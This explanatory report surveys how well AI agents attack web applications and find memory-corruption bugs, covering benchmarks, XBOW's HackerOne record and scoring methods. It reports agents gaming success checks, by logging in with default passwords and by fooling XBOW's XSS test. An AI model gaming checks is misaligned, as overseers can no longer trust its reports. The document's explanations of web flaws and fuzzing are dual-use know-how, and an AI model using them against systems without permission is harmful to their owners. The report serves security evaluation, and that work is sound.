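# How AI hacking ability differs across web, memory-corruption, cryptographic and hardware attacks

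## The kinds of attack and how success is measured

Hacking a computer system means making it do something its security rules forbid, such as handing over a stranger's records or running an outsider's program. Targets range from websites to the chip in a bank card, and human hackers tend to specialise. AI systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the same work, and their ability also varies with the kind of target.

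Two results from 2025 show how wide the gap once looked. In June, XBOW, an autonomous system that attacks web applications, took first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite outsiders to report security flaws (Abdullahi, *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard*, 2025). Two months earlier, Anthropic had entered its model Claude in PlaidCTF, a hard hacking contest that includes attacks on compiled programs, and Claude solved none of the challenges.

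This contrast is less clear than it looks, because some of the gap comes from the difficulty of the contest rather than the kind of attack. PlaidCTF also set web puzzles, and Claude failed those too, as did about 70% of the teams that entered. The contrast is also out of date. By May 2026, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) had reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release, built complete attacks on 18 of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

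### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that could let someone break its security rules. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers flaws in procedures and internal controls as well as code, so a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who asks would count. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to cause a breach.

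A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. Some organizations define the term differently, which affects their statistics. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a vulnerability as a zero-day only if attackers used it before a public patch existed, so a flaw that an AI finds and the maker quietly fixes appears in an AI developer's tally but not in Google's. An N-day is a vulnerability that someone has already disclosed or patched. It stays useful to attackers because many machines get the patch late and because the patch reveals the flaw. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed and work backwards to the mistake (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026).

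Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and AI models are not equally good at both. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave six models the patches for 18 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The first task was to write an input that crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 vulnerabilities, and Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, did it for 11. The second task was to turn a crash into an exploit that ran code of the attacker's choosing. Mythos Preview succeeded on eight and Opus 4.8 on two. The patches pointed to the flaws, so the first task was easier than finding a flaw without that help. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found much weaker evidence of a leap in finding flaws than in exploiting them, partly because earlier models were already good at finding them.

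A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The scaffold can change the result, so a published score reflects both the model and the scaffold. In PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher pasted puzzles into a chat window, and did far better with access to Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with hacking tools. In Lee and Brumley's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited one V8 flaw to run its own code when it worked inside OpenAI's Codex tool, but exploited none in the plain scaffold that every model shared.

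### Five classes of attack

| Class | What the attacker abuses | Everyday example | Access the attacker usually needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | The logic of a website or online service | A shopper changes the order number in a web address and sees someone else's order. | A network connection |
| Memory corruption | A program, usually in C or C++, that reads or writes memory it should not | A doctored photo makes a messaging app run the sender's code. | A network connection if the program opens data from outside; otherwise code already running on the machine |
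| Cryptographic | The mathematics of a cipher or signature, or the software and keys that put it to use | A forged signature makes a fake software update look genuine. | Often no access to the machine: a public key or some recorded messages can be enough |
| Side-channel | An unintended signal, such as timing or power use, that reveals a secret | A program on a shared server works out its neighbour's key from tiny delays. | Usually code on the same machine; sometimes a network connection or the device in hand |
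| Physical | The hardware itself | A thief disturbs the power supply of a stolen phone so that its chip skips the passcode check. | The device in hand |

The access column matters as much as the others. CVSS, the standard scale for rating how severe a vulnerability is, includes a score for access that rises the more remote the attacker can be. According to CERT/CC's *Attack Vector*, this is because the scale assumes that more people can reach a system across a network than can touch it. In Google Cloud's version of the scale, the possible attackers on a "network" vulnerability extend to the entire internet, while a "physical" one requires somebody to handle the vulnerable component. An AI agent can send network traffic and run code without help, but it needs a person to set up the device for a physical attack.

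Attacks are classed by the flaw they exploit, not by how the attacker reaches it. A web page that takes over a visitor's browser through a flaw in V8 is therefore a memory-corruption attack, even though it arrives over the web. The table counts an attack as a web attack only if it targets the site. Attacks in the same class can require different levels of access. Xiao and colleagues also tested models on 21 vulnerabilities in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. To gain full control through any of them, an attacker had to be running code on the machine already, as an ordinary user.

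### Ways of testing

The oldest format is the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle solved by retrieving a string that the organisers have hidden in a program, website or encrypted file. Marking takes no judgement, and human teams play the same puzzles. Anthropic entered Claude in seven human competitions in 2025, some of them about defence, partly to compare it with people and partly because new puzzles cannot have been in the training data. Final rankings don't show how performance changed during a contest. In an invitation-only contest for technology companies, Claude was fourth after solving 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

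Organisers build each puzzle to have a solution, but an attack on real software may not have one. Puzzles also can't separate two models once both score near the maximum. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that the public benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Slater sells a rival way of testing, but Epoch AI reached a similar view of several of these benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks this saturation is one reason some observers considered GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview.

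Other benchmarks use real vulnerabilities, nearly always N-days, but set different goals. In CyberGym, which holds 1,507 past vulnerabilities, the model must cause a crash. In CVE-Bench, it must produce a working attack on one of 40 web applications. In ExploitGym, which has 898 vulnerabilities, it must achieve arbitrary code execution, meaning that the attacker's own code runs on the target. ExploitGym switches off the standard mitigations, the built-in defences that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, while ExploitBench leaves them on. The highest achievable score also differs between benchmarks. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of their vulnerabilities permit code execution at all, so a model that scored 60% would be close to perfect. Most of these tests describe the flaw to the model, so they provide little evidence of whether it could have found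 the flaw alone. Published flaws may also have been in the training data. Xiao and colleagues avoided this in the Windows test by choosing vulnerabilities more recent than any of the models' training.

Bug bounties test AI on live systems, where the companies under attack decide which reports are valid. That is a demanding standard, but a leaderboard counts only successes, and nobody outside XBOW knows how many sites it probed without success. XBOW reports in *The Road to Top 1* that it submitted almost 1,060 reports, of which 208 duplicated known findings and 209 were labelled only "informative". Its staff also reviewed every report before submission. Because XBOW attacked web applications, its rank doesn't measure ability against ciphers or chips.

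Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether an attacker can string many steps together. The score is usually the number of steps completed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used "The Last Ones", a 32-step range from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Ranges are closer to a real intrusion than puzzles are, but an average of 20 steps out of 32 does not show which skill the attacker lacked to get further.

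The most impressive evidence is the discovery of a previously unknown flaw in software that people use, because the model can't have memorised it. Anthropic announced in 2026 that it had found thousands of these flaws, called zero-days, with Mythos Preview, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Such counts don't measure how much of the credit belongs to the model. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of usage credits into the search at the same time, and an older model with that budget might have found many of the same flaws. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, it reported one minor vulnerability and four false alarms.

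### What counts as success

Most of these methods rely on a success check, an automatic test of whether an attack worked. Attacks are well suited to such tests. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) calls offensive success "self-certifying" because a captured flag or a working exploit proves that the attack worked, whereas a repair may block one attack and leave its variants open.

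Passing a check shows only that the AI did what the check tests for. Lee and Brumley object to benchmarks that stop at a crash, because the hard part of exploitation comes afterwards. Their own test measures 16 capabilities, from running the faulty lines of code to arbitrary code execution. In the plain scaffold, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 V8 flaws but reached code execution on none, so the same runs would have scored 66% on a test that counts triggered flaws and zero on one that requires code execution.

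A good check is also hard to fool. For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues required the exploit to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript cannot normally reach, and to fail on the patched version. For one type of web attack, XBOW opens the page in a browser to see whether the injected script runs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an associate professor at New York University who works on XBOW, argues for fixed tests like these over a language model's opinion, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. XBOW acknowledges in its own account that some of its checks use a language model.

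### One attempt or many

Suppose a model breaks into a certain target on 20% of its attempts, and each attempt starts afresh. The chance that it fails ten times running is 0.8^10, about 0.11, so the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The 20% is the model's pass@1 and the 89% its pass@10. In general, for a single task with success chance p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

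The formula is unreliable when applied to the average score of a whole benchmark. An average of 20% could mean that the model solves each task 20% of the time, in which case ten attempts would solve about 89% of the tasks. It could also mean that the model solves half the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the other half, in which case ten attempts would solve about 50%. If the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score stays at 20% however many attempts it makes.

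Real benchmarks lie between these cases because a model has the same knowledge and gaps on every attempt at a task, so one failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail too. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 trials on each of 18 Firefox vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview produced the crash in all 50 trials for seven of them. On CWE-bench, which measures repair rather than attack, the best agent fixed 67.1% of tasks on the first try and 79.2% within four tries. If every task had been equally hard and the tries independent, it would have fixed about 99% within four.

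*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts at solving mathematics problems and at talking models out of their safety rules. The failure rate on each task fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts, but a small share of very hard tasks made the overall success rate rise far more slowly. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) adds that the overall rate has a ceiling, because repetition never solves tasks on which the model's chance of success is exactly zero. Such a task is hard to distinguish from one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, since fifty failures in a row would be expected on either.

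The appropriate measure of success depends on the attacker. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) suggests a measure like pass@10 when a single success is enough, as it is for many attackers. But this assumes that failures have little consequence for the attacker, and an attempt that crashes a live server may alert its owner. Published scores don't use a common measure. In Epoch AI's inventory, the AI Security Institute reports pass@1 on its capture-the-flag challenges, while OpenAI reports pass@12 on its own and pass@16 on its cyber ranges. ExploitBench takes the best of three runs. On the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it succeeded in a median of two runs out of three.

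Attempts also have no standard length. McFadyen and colleagues let models use up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on each of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, and all ten models were still improving at the limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* had found no further gain beyond one million tokens on two older sets of puzzles. The two studies need not conflict, because they used different models and tasks. Newer models also gained more from a large token budget than older ones on most of the benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues examined. A low score on a small budget may only mean that the run stopped too early.

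## Web application attacks

A web application, such as an online shop, a bank's online service or webmail, is a program on a company's server that people use through a browser. Anyone on the internet can send it a request and will usually get a text reply within a second. An attacker needs no special equipment and can keep trying after many failed attempts.

### The main flaws

Many web flaws arise because a site treats a visitor's input as instructions. In cross-site scripting (XSS), the site copies an attacker's text into a page without making it harmless. Another visitor's browser runs that text as code, with that visitor's rights on the site. The attack is "stored" if the text stays on the site, for example in a comment, and "reflected" if it sits in a link that the victim has to open. In SQL injection, the site pastes the visitor's text into a database command. A visitor who types a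 fragment of SQL, the language of such commands, can change the command to read or alter other people's records.

Two other flaws let an attacker make the server fetch something. XML external entity (XXE) flaws arise because XML, a format for structured documents, allows references to outside content. If the site's software follows such a reference in an uploaded document, it may fetch a private file from the server and show it to the attacker. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker makes the server send a request to an address the attacker chooses, often a machine inside the company's network that outsiders cannot reach.

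Broken access control is harder to spot because the request looks normal. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and Melo, 2026) gives the example of a page that checks that a visitor has logged in and then returns any invoice the visitor asks for, without checking whose it is. Business-logic flaws overlap with this group. Each step works as programmed, but together the steps allow something the business never intended, such as two refunds for one order. To recognise these flaws, an attacker has to know what the business meant to allow, which differs between applications.

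### How an agent attacks a site

An agent maps the site's pages and functions and guesses where a flaw might be. It tests the guess by sending a request that would get a different reply if the guess were right. After reading the reply, it either confirms the flaw or makes another guess.

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular, tested models from the second half of 2025. In one challenge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to get into a private chat on a copy of a real app-building platform. It found the site's developer documentation, which listed a function for creating an app. It called that function, received a session token (the string by which a site recognises a logged-in user) and used it to open the chat, finishing in 23 steps. In another challenge, an agent recognised the site's underlying software from the layout of an error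 message, tried a known weakness in that software and finished in six steps.

The scaffold has to keep the agent investigating. In *we built a hackbot* (2026), bug-bounty hunters Thacker and JD describe an agent they built around Claude. Their first version spent about 20 minutes on a site, accepted the first plausible explanation for what it saw and stopped. They then made it turn every result into new tasks. This version wasted hours on sites that offered little to attack, so they added another agent to decide which sites deserved more time.

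### XBOW's record in 2024 and 2025

XBOW's first widely noticed result came from challenges written for the test. In August 2024 its founder, Oege de Moor (2024), in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, compared it with five penetration testers, professionals whom companies pay to attack their systems. The company had commissioned 104 web challenges from security firms, and the testers had 40 hours to solve as many as they could. The most senior tester solved 85%, and XBOW solved the same share in 28 minutes. The next-best tester solved 59%, and all five together solved 87.5%, about three challenges more than XBOW. XBOW beat every tester on the easy and medium challenges but came second on the hard ones.

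The challenges were new, so no model could have memorised the answers. But XBOW was testing its own product, and every challenge had a solution. XBOW has since published the set, so newer models may have seen it in training. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) reuses 22 of the challenges to compare other agents.

XBOW next tested its agents on real software, using web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged programs. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) explains in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* that agents attacked each selected package 100 times for each of several kinds of flaw. The team first had to change the default passwords, because many agents otherwise "solved" a target by logging in as its administrator. The campaign produced 174 reported vulnerabilities, and about 650 more issues had yet to be reported. Reflected XSS made up 46% of the reported flaws. Path traversal,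 which lets an attacker read files outside the folder a site means to share, made up 10%, SSRF 8%, XXE 7% and stored XSS 6%. SQL injection accounted for only one report, less than 1% of the total.

On HackerOne, XBOW attacked live sites without their source code. After its first place in the US in June 2025, it came first worldwide for the second quarter, according to Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*. XBOW gave these outcomes for its nearly 1,060 reports in June:

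| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved: the company fixed the flaw | 130 |
| Triaged: the company acknowledged the flaw but had not fixed it | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of a known finding | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Companies had therefore accepted 433 reports, about 41% of the total. A duplicate usually describes a real flaw that somebody else reported first. If duplicates count as correct, XBOW was right in about 72% of the cases that companies had decided. XBOW also states in its post that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this.

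Certain companies rejected some reports because their programme rules exclude flaws in other firms' software or whole types of flaw. Acceptance rates varied widely between companies. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one commenter counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed at Walt Disney and three out of 43 at AT&T.

Over 90 days, companies rated the severity of 885 XBOW submissions: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. About a third were high or critical. XBOW lists the types of flaw it found on HackerOne, including SQL injection, XXE, SSRF and XSS, but does not give their shares. The Docker Hub percentages describe smaller, open-source programs, so they are a poor substitute.

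Published totals for XBOW's record differ. The figure of roughly 1,060 counts everything XBOW submitted, including duplicates and rejections. Ziegler (2026) was still using it in March 2026 in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*. NYU Tandon credits XBOW with 285 vulnerabilities but does not define the number. It matches neither the 130 resolved reports nor the 433 accepted ones, so it may come from an earlier date or a narrower category. The best available count of flaws that companies had acknowledged as XBOW's own discoveries by June 2025 is 433.

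People still did a good deal of the work. They reviewed every report, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. XBOW's staff also helped interpret each programme's rules and built a scoring system to pick promising sites. One programme removed XBOW because its rules did not allow automatic scanners. According to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, engineers also adjusted the system when a task took more than 100 attempts. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW earned less in bounties than it cost to run. Ziegler maintains that nobody at XBOW helped find or exploit the flaws, and the other accounts do not contradict this.

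### Why XBOW confirmed findings with ordinary code

A model that searches for flaws also reports many that do not exist. Dolan-Gavitt says this happens because vulnerabilities are rare, just as a medical test that is 99% accurate still gives mostly false alarms if the disease is rare enough.

Suppose an agent examines a million places on websites, and 100 of them have a real flaw. Suppose too that the model judges each place correctly 99% of the time. It flags 99 of the real flaws, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 places, which is 9,999 false alarms. In symbols,

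P(flaw | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.01.

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Having a second model check the first helps only to the extent that the second model's mistakes are rare and differ from the first's.

XBOW instead asked the agent for evidence that a simple program could test. For attacks that read private files, the team could plant a long random string in a private file on the server. An agent that returned the string must have read the file, because the string is too long to guess. For SQL injection, XBOW could ask the agent for two requests that should make the database pause for different lengths of time, then send them itself and measure the delays. The same test can be used on every site, though the agent has to work out how to produce the evidence on each one.

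Such tests can have loopholes. Dolan-Gavitt describes three ways in which agents fooled XBOW's XSS check. In one, the agent submitted an address that contained the script itself, and the check did not confirm that the address belonged to a website. Planted strings are much harder to fake, but planting them requires access to the target, which a bounty hunter does not have. De Moor put XBOW's false-positive rate at 0% to 10%, depending on the type of flaw, so the "zero" in Dolan-Gavitt's title is better read as a goal.

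Without fixed tests, about 80% of the raw findings from Thacker and JD's agent were false. The share fell to about 60% after they added a second AI agent whose only job was to disprove the first one's claims. They still found the agent useful despite this error rate.

Fixed tests also limit what an agent can find. Dolan-Gavitt says access-control and business-logic flaws are hard to confirm automatically, because the test would need rules for who should see what. XBOW found an authorisation flaw in Redmine, a project-management program, but only after a person had hidden a secret string where ordinary users should not have been able to read it.

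### Whether AI is best at web attacks

Bounty programmes mostly list websites and online services, and XBOW built its target list from their web domains. Its rise on HackerOne therefore does not show that AI is better at web attacks than at other kinds of attack.

The large share of XSS is weak evidence too. Dolan-Gavitt said in the Hacker News thread that XBOW had found a lot of it mainly because the flaw is so common. The Docker Hub figures also depend on what the agents looked for. XBOW set them to search for XSS, SQL injection, SSRF and ways to read files or run code, and it had automatic tests for all of these. A type of flaw that XBOW neither searched for nor tested for would barely appear in the results, even if the model was good at finding it.

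A fair comparison would give one model targets of similar difficulty in each class and count the failures. XBOW's work on Mythos Preview suggests that the result could differ between models. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that the model was also strong at finding flaws in compiled programs, and that it found more real bugs in Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, and raised fewer false alarms than earlier systems.

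XBOW's HackerOne record shows that by mid-2025 an AI system could find hundreds of real flaws on live websites, mostly of medium severity. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW's average impact score was about 17 out of 50, typical of hunters who report many small bugs. HackerOne later ranked companies and individuals separately, partly because people objected to ranking one person against a funded team.

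### Tests that count the failures

The 40 flaws in *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) are all rated "critical" in severity and date from May and June 2024. An agent can succeed in any of eight ways, including reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unreachable. In the "zero-day" setting, the agent receives only the site and the list of goals, while in the other it also receives the public description of the flaw, as an attacker would with an N-day.

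In the first results, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on at most 13% of the targets when given five attempts and no description. With the description, the best result was 25% according to the paper's results section, although the introduction gives 13%. Agents often explored too little or used their tools badly. One spent its effort scanning parts of the machine that it had been told to ignore.

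On CVE-Bench, the best agent did better without a description of the flaw than with one. Zhu and colleagues traced this to easier flaws that the agent found on its own. In one payroll program, it skipped the listed SQL injection and found another in the login form. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can break into an application by any route, which is what an attacker cares about, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent can find a particular flaw.

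*CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90% on the first version of the benchmark by February 2026. The rise is real, but its size is uncertain because auditors had found problems with how that version judged success, and later versions changed the checks. The vulnerabilities it tested were also nearly two years old by then, so the model may have read about them in training.

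Wiz Research and Irregular built ten new challenges modeled on real breaches, including an exposed database, a stored XSS flaw and a mistake in how a site handled logins. The three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all solved the same nine. The expected cost of a success, including failed runs, was under $1 for six challenges and between $1 and $10 for the other three. Known bounties for the real flaws behind the solved challenges ranged from $2,000 to $27,500. The cost estimate excludes the work of building the agent and choosing a target.

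On the three more expensive challenges, models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs. Wiz Research and Irregular counted these challenges as solved because four or five cheap attempts would probably be enough. Each challenge had a hidden flag, which helped the agents by showing them when they had won. Without that signal, the agents reported more false findings and exaggerated minor ones.

### Results from 2026

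XBOW's internal web benchmark most clearly shows the progress since then. It uses open-source applications frozen at a version with a known flaw, and a model passes only if it proves it can exploit the flaw on the running site. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, which covers XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026), reports a miss rate of 40% for GPT-5 and 10% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it.

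Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 in Ziegler's evaluation, and 55% fewer when both models had the source code. Reading code was its greatest strength, but its performance fell more when it lost access to the live site than when it lost the code, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. An agent that can try a request and see the reply can correct its own mistakes. XBOW sells a system for this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but the finding is consistent with the GPT-5.5 result.

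Ziegler reported that running another model for longer could find more than Mythos Preview at the same estimated cost. Mythos Preview was also worse than Opus 4.6 at judging whether a command was safe to run on a live site (77.8% correct against 81.2%), which matters to anyone trying not to damage the site or alert its owner.

Cheaper models are now good enough for this approach to work. Ziegler told CyberScoop that half a year earlier an open model would lose track of a long task, so extra time did not help. XBOW found that xAI's Grok 4.5 performed close to GPT-5.5 across much of the budget range, though GPT-5.5 peaked slightly higher when both could run for long. Safeguards on the most capable models will not stop web attacks if a cheaper model can find the same flaws.

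Thacker and JD's agent, which drew on their skills as bounty hunters and on commercially available models, found 126 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Of these, 49 were critical and 39 high, a combined 70%, compared with a third of XBOW's a year earlier. The complaint that AI hunters find only minor flaws therefore seems out of date. Companies had accepted or were still reviewing 77 of the reports, had marked 35 as duplicates and had dismissed 14. Thacker and JD report an 89% true-positive rate, but this counts reports still in review as correct and excludes findings they filtered out before submission.

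There is less evidence for models from late 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no separate score for web applications. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, tried to include GPT-6 Astra in a web test in October, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts.

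### Flaws that depend on what the business intended

That test, AnonVul, is the best evidence of what AI still finds hard on the web. Yang and colleagues collected 132 business-logic flaws that developers had disclosed since January 2025. One was in Graylog, a program for managing system logs. Users were supposed to create access tokens, a kind of password for software, only for their own accounts. The program checked whether a user had permission to create tokens, but not whose account the token was for, so an ordinary user could obtain one with the administrator's powers. The program gave the same successful reply to this request as to a legitimate one, so an agent that did not know the rule would see nothing unusual.

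The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code scaffold, found the target flaw in 23% of its attempts. Each attempt had a limit of 20 minutes and $5. Across all six agents, the success rate was 11% when they had only the running application and 18% when they also had the source code. Together, the agents found 63 of the 132 flaws at least once.

Giving agents more time helped little. Yang and colleagues chose ten flaws that every agent had missed, added two newer models, and allowed an hour and $50 per attempt. Eight of the 160 planned attempts succeeded, and five of those would have fitted within the original limits. In one failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full hour and $27.62 testing ideas about password resets and two-factor login, none of which led to the flaw.

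The most common failure, in 35% of failed attempts, was not working out the rule the application was supposed to enforce. On Gitea, a site for sharing code, GPT-5.4 found four genuine defects but did not realise that one of the releases it could read was unpublished and should have been hidden from a user with its level of access. In another 24% of failures, the agent mishandled its own test. For example, one agent deleted a login key while logged in as the key's owner, before checking whether a different user could delete it.

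AnonVul's low scores may understate agents' ability, because it gives credit only for the one flaw that Yang and colleagues chose. An agent that finds a different, equally serious flaw scores zero. CVE-Bench gives credit for other flaws too, and this difference in scoring accounts for part of the gap between 23% and 90%.

Yang and colleagues also removed the names of the applications to stop models from recalling published flaws. When they restored the names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. For one file-sharing program, successes rose from 2 in 12 attempts to 12 in 12. A real attacker can usually see which product a site runs, so the anonymous scores probably understate the danger to well-known software. They are a better guide to the danger to a company's custom site, because a model has read nothing about it.

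Prins predicted this weakness in 2025, when he told CyberScoop that loopholes in a workflow are very hard for an AI to find because it must understand the intent of the application and the business around it. He was only partly right. Thacker and JD's agent at one point used 80% of its tokens trying to log in, but once it could stay logged in, it found many access-control flaws, including ones that let it change other users' data. The two hunters could choose among many sites and report any flaw they found, whereas AnonVul requires finding one particular flaw in one application. AI can find some flaws of this kind across the web, but a company cannot rely on it to find the ones in its own site.

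### Searches with no stated goal

Agents also do worse when nobody tells them where to look. Wiz Research and Irregular repeated their test, this time giving agents the whole domain that hosted the ten challenges and asking them to find vulnerabilities. The agents no longer solved all nine challenges they had solved before, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and tested surface issues, while the human tester narrowed the search after finding an interesting sign.

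The agents missed some surprisingly simple steps. One challenge depended on finding an open folder called "uploads". The agents wrote their own lists of folder names to try, and when a list lacked that word, they moved on to more sophisticated attacks and failed. The one challenge that no model solved required searching public code on GitHub for leaked passwords, but the agents kept attacking the site directly.

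The same thing happened in a real investigation. Wiz gave an agent three folders that an initial scan had found on a compromised server. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, mostly on elaborate attacks against those folders, and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a wider scan, found a management page that still had its default password, and got in within about five minutes. The human had the advantages of having seen the agent fail and of using a list of 350,000 paths, compared with about 60,000 in the initial scan, but the agent could have run a wider scan too.

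A better scaffold can fix part of this. PentesterLab (2026), a web hacking training company, describes a test by Eddie Zhang on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a tool for managing network addresses. An autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, and leading models found it only sometimes. A model running on Zhang's own computer found it every time because the scaffold made it read the program file by file. Almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file. Duarte and colleagues take a similar approach to access control. Their scaffold first maps every route through an application to the code behind it.

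Both methods need the source code. An outsider attacking a company's private site has no list of files to work through and has to find out what is there before deciding what to test.

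## Finding memory-corruption bugs

People who look for memory-corruption bugs often have the source code that a web attacker lacks. Firefox, the Linux kernel and the core of Apple's operating systems are open source, so an agent can read every file and test its guesses on a private copy, where failed attempts don't alert anyone.

### How the bugs arise

C and C++ let a program read and write memory directly and leave the programmer to make sure each access is safe. Suppose a chat program stores a user's nickname in a space for 16 characters. Right after the nickname, it stores the address of the code to run when that user logs out.

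A program might store each account as a record containing a 16-character nickname followed by the address of the code to run at logout. In a buffer overflow, someone enters a 24-character nickname and the program copies it without checking the length. The last eight characters overwrite the address, and at logout the program jumps to wherever they point. In a use-after-free, the program deletes the account but another part of the program keeps using the old record. By then, the memory may hold something else, such as a message the attacker has just sent, which the program reads as an account record. In type confusion, the program treats one kind of data as another. For example, it might read a picture as an account record and use some of the pixels as the address.

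Many of these errors only crash the program, and an attacker must do more work to take control of it. But memory errors account for more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities, according to industry reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla cited in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

### Fuzzing and reading code

The standard way to find these bugs automatically is fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Some memory errors do not crash a program immediately, so testers first build it with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when it accesses memory it should not. Many fuzzers also record which code each input reaches and keep varying the inputs that reach something new. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects this way. Fuzzing can be slow, and Wang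 and colleagues cite a median of 324 days to reveal a flaw.

Fuzzing does badly on bugs that need an unusual sequence of events. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili et al., 2026) describes one in the part of the Linux kernel that combines several network connections into one. To send a packet over all of them, the kernel copies it for each connection except the last, which uses up the original. If another part of the kernel adds a connection at the wrong moment, the code reaches a "last" connection twice and uses a packet it has already freed. The bug survived from January 2022 to March 2026 despite continuous fuzzing. A fuzzer that looks for new code gets no signal that it is close to such a bug, because only the timing is new. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which functions were related and made the fuzzer concentrate on them until the kernel crashed.

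Reading code can also reveal a bug directly. In XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, Bajaj and colleagues' agent found a function that was supposed to reuse a piece of memory if it was large enough. A comment described this correctly, but the test below it was reversed. The mistake shipped in macOS for two and a half years. It is easy to see in the code, whereas a fuzzer would have had to vary both the memory sizes and the data arriving over the network. Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, adds in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that AI tools can notice when code contradicts the specification of an internet protocol, and can check code for machines that the developers have no way to run.

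Reading code without running it also produces false alarms. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 this way and got too many to use the models widely, according to its report *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla's newer agents write an input that should trigger the suspected bug, run it, and dismiss the bug if they can't reproduce it.

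### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

In November 2024, Google reported that its agent Big Sleep had found a memory-corruption flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a much larger test called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real C and Java programs, without human help, for flaws that the organisers had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per competition task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six of them in C. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws.

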